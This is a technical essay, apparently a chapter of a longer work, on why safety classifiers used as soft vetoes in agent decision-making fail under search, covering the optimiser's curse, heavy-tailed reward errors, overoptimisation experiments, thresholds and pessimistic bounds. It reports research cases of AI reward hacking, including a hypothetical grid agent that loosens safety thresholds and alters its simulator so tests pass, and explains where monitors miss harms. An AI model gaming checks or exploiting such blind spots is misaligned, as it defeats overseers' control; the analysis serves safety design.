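Tests of a classifier usually count its mistakes on cases that someone else has chosen, whereas an agent that picks the option with the largest product of usefulness and acceptability score selects the cases itself. Among equally useful harmful options, it prefers the one with the highest score, which is the one the classifier has misjudged most badly. A classifier can therefore be right about 99% of harmful options and still fail to stop the agent in most of its decisions.

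### One miss among 10,000 candidates

Suppose an agent considers 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier misses each harmful action with a probability of 1%, giving it the same score as a safe one, and scores the rest near zero. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

On average there is one miss in the set, so an action picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a missed harm. Whether the agent does harm more often than that depends on how useful the harmful actions are. If usefulness is unrelated to harm, a missed action is one of about 9,900 with a high score, and the agent picks it about 0.01% of the time. If a missed action is 100 times as likely as any given safe action to be the most useful, the agent picks it about 1% of the time. If harmful actions are always more useful than safe ones, as fraud is for the trading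 agent, the agent does harm whenever there is at least one miss, which happens 63% of the time.

The table keeps the harmful share at 1% and changes the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Harmful | Chance of at least one miss | Miss rate needed to keep the chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.001% |

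An agent that searches ten times as many options needs a classifier with a tenth of the miss rate to keep the risk about the same. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmful test cases with no misses.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the 100 harmful actions are all ways of revoking the same encryption key, the classifier will probably miss either all of them or none, and the chance of a miss stays near 1% however many variants the agent tries. With ten different plans in ten variants each, the chance is 9.6%. Correlated errors therefore make a wide search less dangerous in a single decision, but a classifier that misses a plan once will also miss it in every later decision and on every other server that uses the same classifier. Running it again doesn't help much either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies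 how to divide computing power between generating answers and checking them, models the correlation between repeated calls to the same checker.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a milder version of this problem in decision analysis. Someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because an overestimated option is more likely to be picked. In the paper's illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by that much. With 30 options the expected shortfall is about 2.0, and with 10,000 it is about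 3.9.

The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (A simulation error had made the original figures too low.)

For a soft veto, the estimate is the log score, ln *u* + ln *s*. If the errors in ln *s* are normal with spread σ, the largest of N errors grows roughly as

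σ √(2 ln N)

which is slow, since going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by only about 40%. With heavier tails it grows faster. The table shows the level that one error in N exceeds, for three distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

| N | Normal | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 60 |

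The largest of N errors grows in proportion to ln N under the Laplace distribution, whose tail falls exponentially, and as the cube root of N under this Student's t, whose tail falls only as the inverse cube of the error.

An acceptability score cannot exceed 1, so an error can at most remove the veto entirely. For a harmful action that should score 0.001, this takes an error of 6.9 in ln *s*. Errors that large occur for about one such action in 400 billion if the errors are normal, one in 35,000 if they follow the Laplace distribution and one in 1,600 if they follow the Student's t distribution. All three classifiers have the same average squared error, so a test that reports only this average would give them identical results.

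Harmful options can also win because their scores vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n, a method that draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In its main example, the rewards of correct and wrong answers are both normal, with means μ and spreads σ. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the wider spread, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

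n* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²)]

Under a soft veto, harmful options correspond to the wrong answers. Suppose the veto puts their average log score 6.9 below that of safe options. If the spread of their scores is wider by 1.5, the best harmful option catches up with the best safe one at about 40,000 candidates. If it is wider by 2, this happens at about 390. These numbers are only a rough guide because the formula ignores how rare harmful options are.

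The usual Bayesian remedy for the curse, which Smith and Winkler also use, is to move each estimate towards the average across options, moving less reliable estimates further. If options vary with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², each estimate's distance from the average is multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). When all the estimates are equally reliable, this removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent picks the same harmful option. The correction changes the choice only if the designer knows which scores are less reliable, for example because the action is unlike the classifier's training data.

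### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what heavy-tailed errors do to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They write the learned reward U as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. If U is heavy-tailed under the base model, then some model has an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence from the base model as small as one likes. If V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly, so all that extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

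The proof moves a little probability to extreme outputs. If outputs with a reward above t get a total probability of 1/t, they add about 1 or more to the average reward. The cost in divergence is approximately

(1/t) · ln[(1/t) / P(U > t)]

If P(U > t) is 1/t³, the penalty is 0.014 when t is 1,000 and 0.00003 when t is a million. If P(U > t) is e^(−t), the penalty stays near 1 in both cases. With a heavy tail like 1/t³, the model can therefore get the same gain in reward from rarer and more extreme outputs with almost no penalty.

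Light-tailed errors are much less damaging. If the true value V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best model grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Unlike the result about heavy tails, this one requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. In their example, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward has noise with a variance of 4 for options within one standard deviation of the average and is exact for all others. Although the reward is right on average at every true value, nearly all of the very highest rewards go to mediocre options with lucky noise, so the true value of the chosen option never gets much above 1.

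Kwa and colleagues checked which case applies to real reward models by looking at the rewards that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, but the one for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts with high rewards. A model that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so this was a very poor way to exploit the reward model. The search did not cover all possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are also light-tailed.

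The theorem also proves only that a catastrophic model exists, not that training will find it, and a reward with an upper limit rules out such a model. The logarithm of an acceptability score cannot exceed zero, but usefulness often has no upper limit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if the trading agent's profit forecasts have heavy-tailed errors, the largest forecasts can outweigh a veto of any fixed strength. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a stock-trading agent's reward has a drawback, since the agent then has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

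A test with a limited number of candidates may not show which kind of error a system has. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n with up to 512 candidates whose true values were bounded above and below. As the number of candidates grew, the winner's true value kept rising with normal errors, levelled off with Laplace errors, and rose and then fell with Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, even though the theory predicts an eventual fall for every Student's t.

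### Experiments with learned rewards

The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

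gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The quantity d² is the divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score.

According to this formula, a gold score that peaks at 1,000 answers loses its whole gain at about 50 billion answers. Average quality therefore declines slowly, but a veto can fail on a few prompts while the average across all prompts is still rising.

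Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. When the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's rise, the same fraction as in the Bayesian correction, but it never falls. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the associations the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This fits the findings of Kwa and colleagues. The reward models they measured had light tails, so they explain the fall by a dependence between error and true value.

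In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to see how much search a given amount of training data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, and one using ln M explained 99.0%. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. In their theoretical model, the divergence that a designer can safely allow grows with ln M, and searching beyond that limit risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

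Both experiments use one model to judge another. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used questions with known answers, so the true reward was whether the answer was correct. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder reasoning problems quite unlike school mathematics, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with 512 answers.

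These experiments show that learned scores can become less reliable among the options an agent prefers, even with a few hundred candidates. Because the experiments measured quality or correctness, they do not show how often a safety classifier would let a harmful action through.

### Limits on search and what they cost

An agent could pick at random from the options that are good enough, instead of taking the best one it can find. As in the first example, suppose that every harmful action is more useful than all the safe ones, and that the log usefulness of the safe actions is normally distributed. The table compares the rules the agent could use, with usefulness in standard deviations above the average safe action.

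| Agent's choice | Chance of harm | Average log usefulness of a safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 |
| Random from the top 1% by product | 1% | 2.7 |
| Random from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Random from all with a high score | 0.01% | 0 |

Choosing from the top 1% gives up about 30% of the gain in log usefulness and lowers the chance of harm by a factor of 63. This is a good trade-off in this example, but a worse one if a few exceptional options provide most of the value.

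Even an agent that never maximises is limited by its classifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study systems that keep generating answers until one passes a test, such as a set of checks on a computer program. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the test passes all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Then about 10% of the answers that pass are wrong, however many times the system tries. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers carry a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

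Another way to limit search is to keep the agent close to a base policy whose ordinary behaviour is known to be safe. Limiting how much more likely any action can become protects much better against rare harms than limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy. Suppose one in a million of the base policy's actions is harmful. An agent allowed a divergence of 1 could raise that share to about 9.5%. Best-of-six has almost the same divergence, 0.96, but it cannot make any action more than six times as likely, so the harmful share stays below six in a million.

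In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A designer also has to decide where to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the right amount of search, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on the tail of the learned reward for each prompt. Both methods were designed for ordinary rewards. To find where harm begins to rise, the designer would need reliable measurements of rare harms among the selected options.

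Yu and colleagues consider staying near the base policy too conservative, because it penalises all unusual answers, including good ones. They instead penalise an answer according to how unusual the reward model's internal features are for that answer. To measure this, they train a second network to predict those features on typical answers, and use its prediction error on a new answer as the penalty. With 512 answers per question, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school mathematics problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder reasoning problems. Picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model reached 22.1% on the harder problems. A designer could subtract the same penalty from a soft veto's log score, but a harmful action that looks typical would get no penalty.

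*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that some such limit is unavoidable for very capable agents. In its model, an agent that fully optimises an imperfect objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Random or simple behaviour is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. In one example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid with the objective of reducing outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer can correct any one of these failures after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of another.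 A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and a real classifier might generalise better than that.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some objective and some limited degree of optimisation together do better than the best uninformed behaviour. They call this "Goldilocks' law". The law does not specify how much optimisation to allow, and they acknowledge that the limit reduces what the agent can achieve. Best-of-six also reduces what the agent can achieve. If the base policy would produce a brilliant repair once in a million attempts, the agent will find it at most six times in a million.

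## Floors, thresholds and other ways to combine the scores

A component that can veto harmful actions can also veto good ones by mistake. Suppose an agent multiplies the scores of ten components, and each component wrongly gives a score near zero to 1% of good options. If these errors are independent, the share of good options that the agent loses is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

or about 9.6%. With 50 components it would lose 39%. An error rate of 1% may also be optimistic, since even LLaDA-Guard flagged one in eight harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

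Wrongful vetoes can also allow harm. Suppose the server agent can only compress the logs or delete the backups, and the classifier gives both actions a score of 0.001. The products are 0.0006 for compressing and 0.00095 for deleting, so the agent deletes the backups, even though the classifier scored the deletion correctly.

### What a floor prevents and what it permits

A designer can limit wrongful vetoes with a score floor, ε, by replacing each score s with

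s′ = ε + (1 − ε) · s

A floor of ε raises a score of zero to ε and leaves a score of 1 unchanged. With a floor of 0.01, one mistaken component can lower a good option's product by at most a factor of 100, so the option still wins if it is more than 100 times as useful as its rivals.

The floor caps the veto strength on harmful options at the same 1/ε. To stop the trading agent from committing fraud, which can earn it 1,000 times as much as an honest trade, ε has to be below 0.00099. With a floor that low, the agent will choose a good trade that the classifier wrongly scores at zero only if the trade is about 1,000 times as profitable as the alternatives, and hardly any good trades are.

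Floors work better when several components check for harm. Suppose ten safety classifiers each have a floor of 0.1. A mistaken veto by one classifier lowers a good option's product tenfold, while vetoes by three lower it a thousandfold. If each classifier wrongly vetoes 1% of good options and their errors are independent, three or more will veto the same good option only about 0.01% of the time. But if only one of the ten detects a new kind of harm, the veto strength is 10, whereas without the floor it could have been 1,000 or more.

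### How other fields handle overconfident experts

Statisticians met this problem when combining Gaussian processes, which are models that predict a number and a variance. Multiplying their predictions weights each one by the inverse of its variance. If one model predicts that a flat will sell for £200,000 with a standard deviation of £50,000, and another predicts £400,000 with a standard deviation of £5,000, the combined prediction is about £398,000. The second model in effect vetoes the first, even if its confidence is unjustified.

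Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, raise each expert's distribution to a power that depends on the input. The power is the reduction in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) that the expert's training data produced at that point. For a Gaussian prediction, this is

ln(standard deviation before training / standard deviation after training)

If the second model's standard deviation was already £5,000 before training, the power is ln 1 = 0 and the model has no effect on the product. If training reduced the standard deviation from £100,000 to £5,000, the power is 3.0.

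Cao and Fleet tested this on three datasets with 512 experts, each trained on 256 data points. They measured the standardised negative log probability of the correct answers, where lower is better. The plain product scored between 205 and 3,623, and the weighted product between −2.6 and −0.2. In one test on the prices of UK apartments, the plain product's predictions were about as accurate as the weighted product's (squared errors of 0.00218 and 0.00214) but far too confident, so it scored 244 compared with −0.19.

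Some of that gain may come from scaling the powers to sum to one, which Cao and Fleet also did. This prevents the same evidence from being counted many times when 512 experts have overlapping training data. According to *Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2015), a model combined this way returns, as it should, to what it predicted before training when it is far from the data, but overestimates the variance near the data, especially when there are many experts.

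Researchers working on multimodal autoencoders have tried replacing the product with a mixture. These networks compress different views of the same thing, such as a photograph and its caption, into a shared code from which they can reconstruct either view. Each view has its own encoder, which outputs a distribution over possible codes. In *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models*, Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) argue that training is likely to leave the encoders with miscalibrated precision, so one overconfident encoder can spoil the product of their distributions.

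They trained their mixture model and an earlier product model on handwritten digits paired with photographs of house numbers showing the same digit. When the models generated new pairs, the two digits matched 42.1% of the time with the mixture and 12.7% with the product, compared with about 10% by chance. When the models generated a house number from a handwritten digit, the digits matched 86.4% of the time with the mixture and 9.5% with the product. The models also differed in other ways, but changing only the combination rule in the earlier model's code seemed to improve that model.

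The product did better on one measure, which was how often the model's code identified the digit on the house number. Given both pictures, the product's accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 68.0% for the mixture, for which Shi and colleagues report a single figure. Given only the house number, the product's accuracy fell to 9.1%, so it had apparently relied on the handwritten digit.

Later work found problems with the mixture. According to *A tutorial on multi-view autoencoders using the multi-view-AE library* (2024), training uses each view's distribution separately, so it does not explicitly pool information from several views. *Mixture-of-experts VAEs can disregard variation in surjective multimodal data* (2022) analyses pairs in which one view is only a label shared by many examples. With such pairs, the model can learn the average example for each label and miss how the examples vary.

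Neither remedy suits a safety veto. In these fields, wrongly trusting an expert and wrongly ignoring one both reduce accuracy somewhat, but in a safety system, ignoring a correct warning does far more harm than trusting a false one. If a designer reduced the safety classifier's exponent on unfamiliar inputs, as Cao and Fleet's method does for uninformed experts, the exponent would approach zero for a novel harm. Any positive score to the power of zero is 1, so the veto would disappear on the most unfamiliar inputs. A mixture would bring back the weighted average, in which a high usefulness score can make up for a safety score of zero.

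Cao and Fleet also note that an expert's prediction is irrelevant if training did not reduce the expert's uncertainty, but that a large reduction does not guarantee a reliable prediction.

### Is multiplication to blame?

A defender of the soft veto can argue that most of its failures come from the classifier, and that any other rule would suffer from the same bad scores. One way to test this is to compare three harmful options, which the classifier gives acceptability scores of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, with a safe option that scores 0.99. The table shows how useful each harmful option must be, as a multiple of the safe option's usefulness, before the agent prefers it.

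| Rule | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99 | 2 | 1 |
| Product with a floor of 0.05 | 17 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Product with *s* cubed | 970,000 | 7.8 | 1 |
| Expected loss subtracted | 98,000 | 980 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | never preferred | never preferred | 1 |

The fourth rule counts harm as a loss 1,000 times as large as the safe option's usefulness.

The objection holds for the last column. The third harmful option has the same score as the safe one, so no rule that relies on this score and favours usefulness can exclude it without also excluding the safe one. A threshold of 0.995 would exclude both.

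The choice of combination rule matters for middling scores. A score of 0.5 is a clear warning, but the product turns it into a disadvantage of only 2 to 1, while a threshold blocks the option completely. How much the rule matters depends on how many novel harms get such scores. A classifier trained on balanced data gives 0.5 if its output drifts all the way to the default, and the early Polish classifier gave harmful new prompts average scores of roughly 0.73 to 0.81. All of these scores are below a threshold of 0.95. However, Llama-Guard rated many of the harmful requests in HarmBench as safe with high confidence, and a different rule would not have helped with those.

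### Thresholds

Using a threshold requires less of a classifier than multiplying scores does. The classifier only has to score harmful options below the threshold and safe ones above it. A threshold above 0.5 blocks a harmful option that scores 0.5 just as well as one that scores 0.000001, so the designer does not have to verify very small acceptability scores.

Rescaling is also less of a problem for a threshold, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer corrects a balanced classifier for a harm rate of one in 1,000, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.999, and the product loses its already weak veto. An unchanged threshold of 0.95 would also let the option through, but the designer can apply the same correction to the threshold. It then becomes 0.99995 and blocks the same options as before.

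A threshold of 0.95 can also block safe options. If all unfamiliar actions score 0.5, it blocks the harmless ones along with the rest. It rejects an option that scores 0.949 and keeps one that scores 0.951, although the classifier hardly distinguishes between them. When every option fails, the agent needs a safe fallback. A designer could rank the remaining options by their products, but their acceptability scores would all lie between 0.95 and 1, so acceptability could change the relative size of two products by a factor of at most about 1.05.

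Thresholds can also trigger warnings over a longer period. *ProbGuard* (2025) monitors systems such as simulated self-driving cars, predicts the probability that they will remain safe, and gives a warning when that probability falls below a limit. A higher limit never delays the first warning and may make it earlier, but it usually causes more false alarms.

The best direct comparison of blocking with advice is in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents a second model that predicted whether a proposed action would break a safety rule. In one version, the agent could consult the prediction but didn't have to follow it. In the other, a gate blocked any action predicted to break a rule and sent it back for revision. The table shows the results on office-style digital tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

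| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, while advice made two of them less safe. With the gate, three agents completed fewer tasks, and the average task used 6.3 times as many tokens. The gate was less successful on simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial.

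Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions with good overall accuracy could still miss many risky actions. A gate would let those actions through, and so would multiplying the scores. Some of the safety gains persisted when they corrupted the predictions, so the benefit may come partly from making the agent reconsider, whatever the prediction was. The gate acted on a yes-or-no prediction, so the experiment supports hard vetoes in general but doesn't show which numerical threshold to use.

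### Larger exponents and expected losses

Raising the acceptability score to a higher power makes the agent more cautious without a sharp cut-off, but it also gives more weight to small differences between harmless options. As the exponent grows, the agent increasingly picks the option with the highest acceptability score and ignores usefulness. In practice, tuning has sometimes produced low exponents instead, as in Hydra-MDP, where they were typically no higher than 1.

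Subtracting the expected loss avoids the product's mistake of counting harm as zero. If p is the probability of harm and L the loss it causes, an option that achieves u when it goes well is better than doing nothing only if

p < u / (u + L)

This threshold changes with the stakes. For a fraud that would earn 1,000 and cause a loss of 1,000,000, it is just under 0.001. If the classifier gives the fraud a 50% probability of harm, the agent rejects it because that probability is far above the threshold.

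The rule requires calibrated probabilities as well as an estimate of the loss, and the hardest probabilities to measure are now for cases that are almost certainly harmless, rather than almost certainly harmful. A soft veto on a detected harm depends on whether acceptability is 0.001 or 0.000001. Under this rule, with a loss of 1,000,000, the agent's choice can depend on whether the probability of harm is 0.0001 or 0.000001, since the expected losses are 100 and 1. Testers would need millions of labelled cases to confirm the lower figure.

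Imprecise scores also make the rule overcautious. In the comparison of three harmful options, the safe option has an estimated 1% probability of harm, which makes its expected loss ten times its usefulness, so the agent would rather do nothing if it could. The most relevant evidence in favour of the rule is the reward predictor that Kang and colleagues trained for image classification, which abstained more often as images became less familiar. Its penalty for errors was fixed, so nobody had to estimate how bad each error would be.

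### The lowest score of several classifiers

An agent with several safety classifiers can use the lowest of their scores. If four classifiers miss a harmful action and the fifth gives it 0.001, using the lowest score keeps the full veto, while averaging would almost remove it. This method also avoids counting shared evidence repeatedly. If all five give a safe action 0.9, their product is 0.59, but the lowest score is still 0.9.

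In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the correct member's, so an agent that uses it never underestimates the risk.

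For classifiers, this means that at least one has to recognise each harm. If each of five classifiers independently misses 10% of novel harms, all five miss the same harm only once in 100,000 cases. But networks trained on the same examples are unlikely to fail independently. They may also default to the same score, and if all five scores are near 0.5, the lowest is too.

Taking the lowest score means that a false alarm from any one classifier is enough to lose a good option. If each classifier wrongly scores 1% of good options near zero, and these errors are independent, five classifiers lose 4.9% of good options and ten lose 9.6%, the same as with the product. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of networks were better calibrated on distorted images, but they averaged the networks' predictions, so their results support training several networks more than they support taking the lowest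 score.

### A pessimistic bound on harm

Real committee members are not equally credible, and for almost any action some far-fetched theory predicts a disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict the committee to theories that are plausible given the data. They start with a prior probability for each theory and use Bayes' rule to update it. They then rank the theories from most to least probable and keep the nth theory if

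P(theory n) ≥ α · [P(theory 1) + … + P(theory n)]

where α sets how plausible a theory must be. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories they keep. The table gives a made-up example for the server agent.

| Theory | Probability of theory | Predicted probability of harm | Kept if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.082 |
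| 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The average prediction, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.093. With α at 0.05, the bound is 0.9, so the pessimistic acceptability score is 0.1. With α at 0.1, only the first two theories remain and the bound is 0.002, which is far less cautious than the average, so the method is pessimistic only if α is small enough.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true risk, however much data arrives and whatever actions the agent considers. The data need not be independent. But if the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee would require α to be below one in 100 million. Theories that the data have made very improbable could then still block an action.

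The team tested the bound in a simple simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, which imitated a conflict between profit and safety. A hidden list of ten binary values determined the average rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory with equal prior probability. Different guardrails rejected any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a limit.

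With α near zero, the pessimistic guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, and sometimes worse, with both less reward and more explosions. A 95% guarantee in this game would require α below 0.00005, where the agent can do almost nothing. At large values of α, the bound usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

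Even so, the pessimistic bound has an advantage over any single classifier on novel harms. If the training data contain no key revocations, they cannot rule out either the theory that revoking the backups' encryption key is harmful or the theory that it is safe. If both theories were plausible at the start, the bound keeps both and uses the one that predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair, in which one theory predicts harm and the other predicts only what the sensors will record as harm. A cautious guardrail can retain both theories and block tampering with the sensors.

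The same caution applies to any unfamiliar but harmless action if some plausible theory predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also list the difficulty of computing each theory's probability and the risk that an agent will find loopholes in a learned estimate of the bound. The guarantee also fails if the true theory is missing from the set. For example, if none of the theories includes the link between the key and the backups, the bound can miss the harm as completely as a classifier can.

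*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this kind of reasoning central to a proposed system called Scientist AI, arguing that ignoring competing explanations leads to overconfident and potentially harmful predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed safety argument for the system's predictor. The paper's guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. With a limit of 2.2, for example, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000, even though a threshold on absolute risk might ignore such a small probability.

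The method clips every probability to between ε and 1 − ε to avoid infinite log-odds, and this clipping works like a score floor for small risks. If ε is 0.001, a rise from one in a million to one in 2,000 doesn't change the score. Withholding an answer must also be safe in itself, so an agent needs a conservative default action.

Bengio and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm through many coordinated underestimates of risk. The proof does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data, such as those a classifier makes when it has never seen a key revocation. They also acknowledge that a predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries after any finite amount of training.

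### Referring unfamiliar actions to a person

If a classifier cannot judge an unfamiliar action, the agent can pause and ask someone who can. To do this, the agent needs a reliable signal that the action is unfamiliar. The acceptability score may not provide one, since a novel harm can score 0.99. Capelli and colleagues note that methods for estimating a classifier's confidence often fail on out-of-distribution inputs. Some detectors designed for such inputs need examples of them to train on, and developers rarely have examples of the novel harms that worry them most.

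The detection rates that Rashid and colleagues measured on images give an idea of the reviewer's workload. After training on CIFAR-10, their detector wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images and accepted 6% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, refers any chosen action that the detector rejects, and chooses a novel harmful action once in 10,000 decisions. The reviewer would see about 50 familiar actions a day and one novel harm every 11 days, or more than 500 false alarms for each novel harm. If the reviewer recognised 90% of the novel harms referred, the detector and reviewer together would stop about 85% of all novel harms. At the CIFAR-100 rate, where the detector accepted 26% of unfamiliar images, they would stop about 67%.

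A threshold rejects every unfamiliar harmless action. If these actions are referred to a reviewer instead, the reviewer can approve them, but this takes time and delays the actions. Good calibration can reduce both the time and the delay, as it did in Pham and colleagues' test, where the better-calibrated guard referred far fewer cases.

A reviewer may also know things that are missing from the training data. An administrator who knows that the backups depend on an encryption key can reject a request to revoke it, whatever the classifier's score. But the administrator can do this only if the agent asks. A command to revoke a key looks much like other routine commands, and if the detector treats it as familiar and the classifier scores it at 0.99, the agent will revoke the key without asking.
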